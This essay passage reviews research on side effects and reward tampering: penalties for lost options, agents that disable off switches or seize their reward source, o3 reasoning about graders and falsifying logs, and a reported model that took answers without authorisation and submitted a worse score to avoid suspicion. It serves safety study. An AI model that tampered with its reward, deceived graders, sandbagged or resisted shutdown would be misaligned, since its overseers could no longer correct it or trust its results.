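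Wang and colleagues' method divides the latent state into parts and gives the policy only one of them. One version withholds everything that is uncontrollable or irrelevant to the reward, so the policy receives no information about the bird. The other withholds only what is uncontrollable, so the policy still receives information about the bird. They used the second version in their main experiments because the first took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. Their good results therefore don't show that an agent benefits from ignoring its side effects. Even in the first version, the full model has to represent the bird because it learns by reconstructing whole observations.

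Bisimulation ignores both the bird and the vase, but some recent models keep information about such things. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the four groups its own part of the latent state, which might let a designer monitor side effects separately. *CF-JEPA* (2026) trains without rewards and separates only what the agent can control from what it can't, so a vase that the agent can break should stay in the part used for control.

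### Not knowing and not caring

A robot with the three-location model breaks the vase because it doesn't predict the breakage. A robot with the full six-state model and the same reward predicts the breakage but still takes the direct route, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

These failures need different remedies. If a robot's model predicts that the vase will break but its reward ignores the vase, a better model won't help, but the owner can change the reward and have the robot plan again. Correction is harder if the model never predicts breakages, because a penalty for them has no effect until the robot learns how its routes affect the vase, and it may break a few vases while learning.

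Saisubramanian and colleagues add that an agent may observe an effect without recognising it as unwanted, as when a robot sees the scratch it has made on a wall. They also argue that side effects don't always mean an agent has the wrong goal. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move off the road. The goal was sensible, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds.

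Saisubramanian and colleagues have an agent learn a penalty for side effects from feedback, and they limit how much task performance it may give up to avoid them. With a limit of 0.1 the robot can take the detour, but with a limit of 0.05 it must break the vase. Because the task comes first, they don't recommend this method where safety is critical. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead puts a constraint on harm first, and the agent pursues its task only in ways that meet it.

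### When the objective omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that an incomplete objective can do great harm even if everything in it is worth having. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can increase an attribute in its objective by reducing one that was left out. Each attribute has a minimum value.

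If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, since otherwise the agent could still trade some of it away. That outcome isn't always bad for the person. It becomes bad under two further conditions:

- Any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when the benefit of having more of an attribute shrinks towards zero relative to its cost in resources.
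- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. However low a level of utility one names, the person ends up below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. None of these can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total value of 16, and the system maximises only revenue and quality. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who checked only the early results would think the objective was working.

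Diversity falls even if the system has no model of it, because resources are limited and the system finds changes that raise revenue and quality. But the theorem depends on this competition for resources. The vase competes with the robot's task only because it stands on the shortest route, and the loss can't exceed the value of one vase.

One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example, this would leave the total at 16, because revenue and quality would have no room to grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that also changing the objective regularly can lead to the best outcome. The system could first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then trade well-being for quality in the same way, for a total of 20. But to hold an attribute constant, the agent has to predict how its actions affect that attribute, which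 requires a broader model than the objective alone does.

### Penalties for lost options

Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have designed penalties that discourage side effects without naming them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

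Here x is the current state, and b is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. Without discounting, it is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching s. The agent's reward falls by β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot can walk freely between the three locations but nobody can mend the vase. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all six states. Breaking it puts three of them out of reach, so d is 3/6 = 0.5. The direct route is then worth 1 − 0.5β, and the robot takes the detour if β is above 0.2. But if we compute the same penalty with the three-location model, d is zero for both routes because the robot can always reach all three locations, so it breaks the vase however large β is.

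Like value iteration, the exact calculation quickly requires too much computation as the number of features grows, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. Krakovna and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, with a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

The agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline with which the current state was compared. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt, where it would break. Comparing each action with doing nothing on that step avoided both problems.

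Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their penalty attainable utility preservation. It uses auxiliary reward functions, which measure what else the agent could achieve:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, to discourage actions such as disabling the agent's off switch to preserve its future options.

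In five grid worlds, an agent that planned with this penalty and a perfect model avoided every side effect tested. A model-free version failed only the off-switch test, where the effect of disabling the switch was delayed. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty works because an action that destroys options for one goal tends to destroy them for many others.

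Adding reward functions increases what the agent must represent, as it does for value-equivalent models. A random reward function over the robot's six states will almost certainly depend on the vase, but one over only the three locations can't. The added reward functions can therefore protect the vase only if someone has included it in the states or observations.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger environment from *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The agent earns rewards for adding or removing certain cells in a grid and can disturb patterns of green cells on the way. The single auxiliary reward came from a network that had learned to compress each whole observation into one number. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. It earned less reward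 than the ordinary agent on one task and about as much or more on the others. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because the owner may later want something else done in the same place. They pay the agent a bonus for remaining able to do unknown future tasks:

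bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s) is the best value the agent could achieve on it from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and all states were equally likely to be the goal. Breaking the vase would make half of these tasks impossible for the robot.

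With exact values, the agent avoided a vase on its shortest path and didn't push a box into a corner, which an ordinary agent did. With values from a neural network, it still caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 1.04 in the largest puzzle, where the ordinary agent caused 3.

The bonus also needs a baseline, or the agent again takes the sushi to keep it available for future tasks. The 2020 version counts a future task only to the extent that it would still be possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. This handles some delayed effects better than a step-by-step comparison. Suppose the agent opens a door to go out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the step-by-step comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door.

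All these methods protect the agent's own options, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this point about the two later ones. A spill that the robot could mop up at any time takes away few of its options, but a person might slip on it before the robot cleans it up.

### Does a narrow model prevent harmful plans?

An agent can't plan to use something that its model omits, so a narrow model may have a safety advantage. In the sushi test, the agent with no bonus went straight to its goal and left the sushi alone. An agent given a bonus for future tasks, without a baseline, had a reason to take it. Both agents could observe the sushi, so the difference came from their rewards. But a planner whose model left out the sushi couldn't have planned to take it, whatever its reward.

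This advantage doesn't extend to things that help with the task. In *Conservative Agency*, an ordinary model-free agent disabled its off switch because being shut down would have kept it from getting the reward. A model trained only to predict reward would therefore benefit from including the switch. The same applies to people who can help or stop the agent, and possibly to the process that produces its reward. The agent learned to disable the switch by trial and error, so having no model at all didn't prevent the harm.

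A narrow model therefore keeps the agent from deliberately misusing things, but mainly things that are useless for its task. The agent can still damage those things by accident, and the penalties above can't prevent that unless its model includes what it might damage. When the agent works near things that people value, the risk of accidental damage seems to outweigh the protection.

### Side effects in current agents

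Agents built on language models now do office work and programming, where a side effect may be an email to the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked every change an agent made against a list of those the user had authorised. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs counted as successful.

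Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The test counted any change made before asking for clarification as unauthorised, and agents made one in 38.8% of these runs. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does something extra while completing the user's request. Success rates were a poor guide to side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both succeeded about 88% of the time, but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs, respectively. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

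The rate was much higher for coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (November 2026), which tests whether agents cause unintended harm while completing harmless requests. On average, they completed over 95% of the tasks, but only 37% safely. The tasks were selected to study this failure, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in everyday programming.

Each agent received the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, along with an instruction to ask about ambiguous requests, so missing information can't explain the office results. The agents may have failed to predict what their actions would change, or predicted the changes without recognising that the user hadn't authorised them. One could test this by asking an agent to list the effects of an action before taking it. If the agent lists an unauthorised change and makes it anyway, a better world model is unlikely to help.

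## Must a reward-maximising agent model the source of its reward?

An agent's reward comes from something physical, such as a program on a computer, a sensor, or a person pressing a key. An agent that can interfere with this source may get more reward that way than by doing its task. The robot can ignore the vase because breaking it doesn't change the score, but the source of the reward determines the score. Any reward-maximising agent might therefore seem to need a model of that source.

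### What tampering is worth

Suppose the robot now sorts parcels, and a computer in the next room gives it a reward of 1 for each step of work. With γ = 0.9, working forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot could instead spend k steps without reward reaching the computer and editing its program so that it gives a reward of 2 per step forever after. That plan is worth 20 × 0.9^k, or 14.6 for k = 3. It is worth more than sorting parcels at k = 6 (10.6), but not at k = 7 (9.6).

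A model that is value-equivalent only for policies that never tamper can leave out the computer. It might predict that the robot would go back to earning 1 per step after three unpaid steps, making the trip worth only 7.3. A robot that plans with this model keeps sorting parcels. A model that is value-equivalent for all policies must value the trip at 14.6. MuZero's loss wouldn't require that figure until the robot had tried the trip.

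Even a model that evaluates every policy correctly only has to predict the rewards. For k = 3, it needs four latent states: three to count the completed steps of the trip and one that gives a reward of 2. The same four states would describe a three-step training course that ends in a pay rise.

The cause of the higher pay matters only if it affects later payments. Suppose that, after each step at the higher rate, there is a 10% chance that an inspector undoes the edit and locks the computer. An inspector wouldn't cancel a genuine pay rise, so the model now needs separate states for the edit and the genuine rise. The trip is worth 11.1, which is still more than sorting. If the chance of inspection is 20%, the trip is worth only 9.9, and the robot does better to keep sorting. Knowing more about the reward process can therefore also give an agent a reason not to tamper with it.

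### Two explanations for the same rewards

In their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a very capable agent would consider tampering even if it had never done so. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a box that displays a number showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera reads. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit all past rewards equally well.

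The agent could find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, and its best plan would be to control the camera's input. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera, then stops anyone from removing it.

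The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out almost certain that the box, rather than the camera, determines its reward.
- Experiments are cheap.
- It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control of its reward, if necessary by overpowering people.

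The parcel robot shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose it gives probability q to the hypothesis that editing the program would raise its pay, and a test that takes one unpaid step would settle the matter. Testing is worthwhile if

0.9 × (14.6q + 10(1 − q)) > 10

which requires q to be above about 24%. If the test costs only a tenth of a step's pay, 2.4% is enough.

Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth and a computer that scores the game, and the program has few ways to test the difference by making chess moves. If designers tried to rule out the camera hypothesis by covering the camera and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid, the agent's experience would still fit a version of the camera hypothesis in which reward is what the camera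 records when nobody presses the button.

The first assumption already includes much of what is in question here. Cohen supports it by pointing out that an agent facing new tasks has to work out what earns reward. But an agent can know that finishing a level earns reward without representing the device that reports the result.

### Designs that remove the incentive

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper also depends on what it maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this using causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects and mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If no such path runs through the computer's program, the parcel robot has no reason to edit the program.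 But a path doesn't prove there is an incentive, because the effect along it may be zero.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects this, and stepping on certain squares switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

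One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The parcel robot would then count future work at 1 per step, whatever reward the edited program gave, so the trip would be worth 7.3. In the grid, if such an agent foresees that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended. The second agent does better here, though Everitt and colleagues note that the first is better at protecting a good reward function from accidents.

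An agent can also get undeserved reward from a correct reward function by changing what the function observes. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy by Bill Hibbard, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera currently shows. It works only if the agent's model keeps track of the real diamonds. Training the model to predict observations encourages this, because the pictures can come off and reveal what is behind them, but training it only to predict the original reward doesn't, because a picture gives the same reward as a diamond. This remedy therefore needs a broader model than reward maximisation does.

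### Leaving the outside world out of the model

These diagrams describe the real environment, but an agent plans with the model it has learned, and that model may contain routes to reward that don't exist. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) address this problem with an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator types in its rewards. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode, so nothing it causes outside can affect that reward.

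The agent might learn that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has altered the memory, both models fit the agent's experience. An agent that learned the memory model might see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues' solution makes the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model's initial probability includes a factor β^s, where s is the number of bits of memory it needs and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra bits divide this factor by 1,024. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode.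 They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches one.

The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. This is plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but the evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten benchmark tasks and found that successful agents generally used wider networks for tasks with more state variables. But the networks for two 24-variable tasks had 400 and 1,600 units, and none of the comparisons added an outside world to an existing task. The agent is also theoretical and would need far too much computation to run.

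### Reward as a training signal

The arguments so far concern agents that choose actions in order to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because during training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training hasn't strengthened any decision made in order to get the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button, because that would train it to do something other than tidy up.

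One objection is that training selects the agents that get the most reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If MuZero's model valued the trip to the computer at 14.6, for example, its search would choose the trip. A gap in its model keeps such an agent from tampering, and exploration could close that gap.

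Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already reason about reward by then, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning. Turner's essay acknowledges that it doesn't analyse this case.

### When training forces a model of the grader

Much of the reward that language models receive in reinforcement learning comes from graders, which are programs or other models that score their answers. If there is one grader and its standards never change, a model can get a perfect score through fixed habits, without representing the grader. Fixed habits are not enough when different graders reward different behaviour on the same request.

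Suppose a model is asked to fix many programs. One grader scores half of the answers, giving 1 for a short fix and 0 for a long one, and another scores the rest the opposite way. Without any clue to which grader will score an answer, no policy can average more than 0.5, so training can't force the model to tell the graders apart. If a clue in the files identifies the grader correctly 90% of the time, a policy that uses it averages 0.9, while one that ignores it averages 0.5 and has a normalised regret of 0.44. A model with low regret must then distinguish the two cases, for the same reason that an agent must remember whether it is day or night.

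That doesn't require a model of the grader, because a rule such as "if there is a test file, keep the fix short" is enough. But covering 20 graders and 1,000 kinds of request would take 20,000 such rules. A model that stored 20 descriptions of what graders reward could derive the right response to each combination, and could handle a new kind of request from a familiar grader. Low regret requires only that the model distinguish between these cases, but limited capacity and new tasks both favour storing the distinction as knowledge about graders.

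Changing one fact can distinguish knowledge of a grader from a list of clues and responses, as in the example of the more fragile vase. We can teach the model something new about a grader, without training it on any task, and then check whether its behaviour changes wherever that fact matters.

### Evidence from language models

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a test much like this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

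| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed list of clues and responses can't easily explain the late version's behaviour, because both copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had read. Tests of coding-style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, gave a similar result. The grader's influence tended to grow during training across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of this trend varied between them. The balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

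These results fit the theory, but they don't show that conflicting graders caused the increase. One could test this by comparing training runs that differ only in how many graders they use. The 16-point difference in the early version may partly reflect what the model had read about AI training.

Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than instructions because a model may recognise a stated grader preference as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

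Modelling a grader is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers intended. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the same o3 training run in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The model reasoned more and more about rewards, graders and oversight, and sometimes searched its files for a grader. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare in its training environments.

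In one test, the model learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased substantially over training. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent deployment. One explanation is that the evaluation matters to the decision only when scoring well conflicts with being deployed.

An agent can also exploit a grader without modelling it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a language model answers a question and then grades its own answer, and the grade is its reward. Writing 1 earns a reward of 1 however bad the answer is, which is 0.4 more than an honest grade of 0.6 would earn. The models in the experiments inflated their grades. The rule "always write 1" is enough to do this, just as "at the door, go straight" was enough for the robot.

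Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To hide the copying, the model needed some idea of who might be checking, which it wouldn't have needed just to copy the answers.

Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model represents, because the model may mention a grader without acting on the thought. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore records separately whether the reasoning mentions a supposed grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. A model may also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and reward appeared in 54.9% of samples late in this training run but in 2.7% from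 the released model. Falsification and other misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has just stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and reward.

Safety training may not remove the pressure towards such reasoning. A comment on the forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes researchers who gave safety-trained models more capabilities training and saw reasoning about the reward process increase. Such reasoning appears to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about oversight or reward in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. They counted only what the models wrote down.
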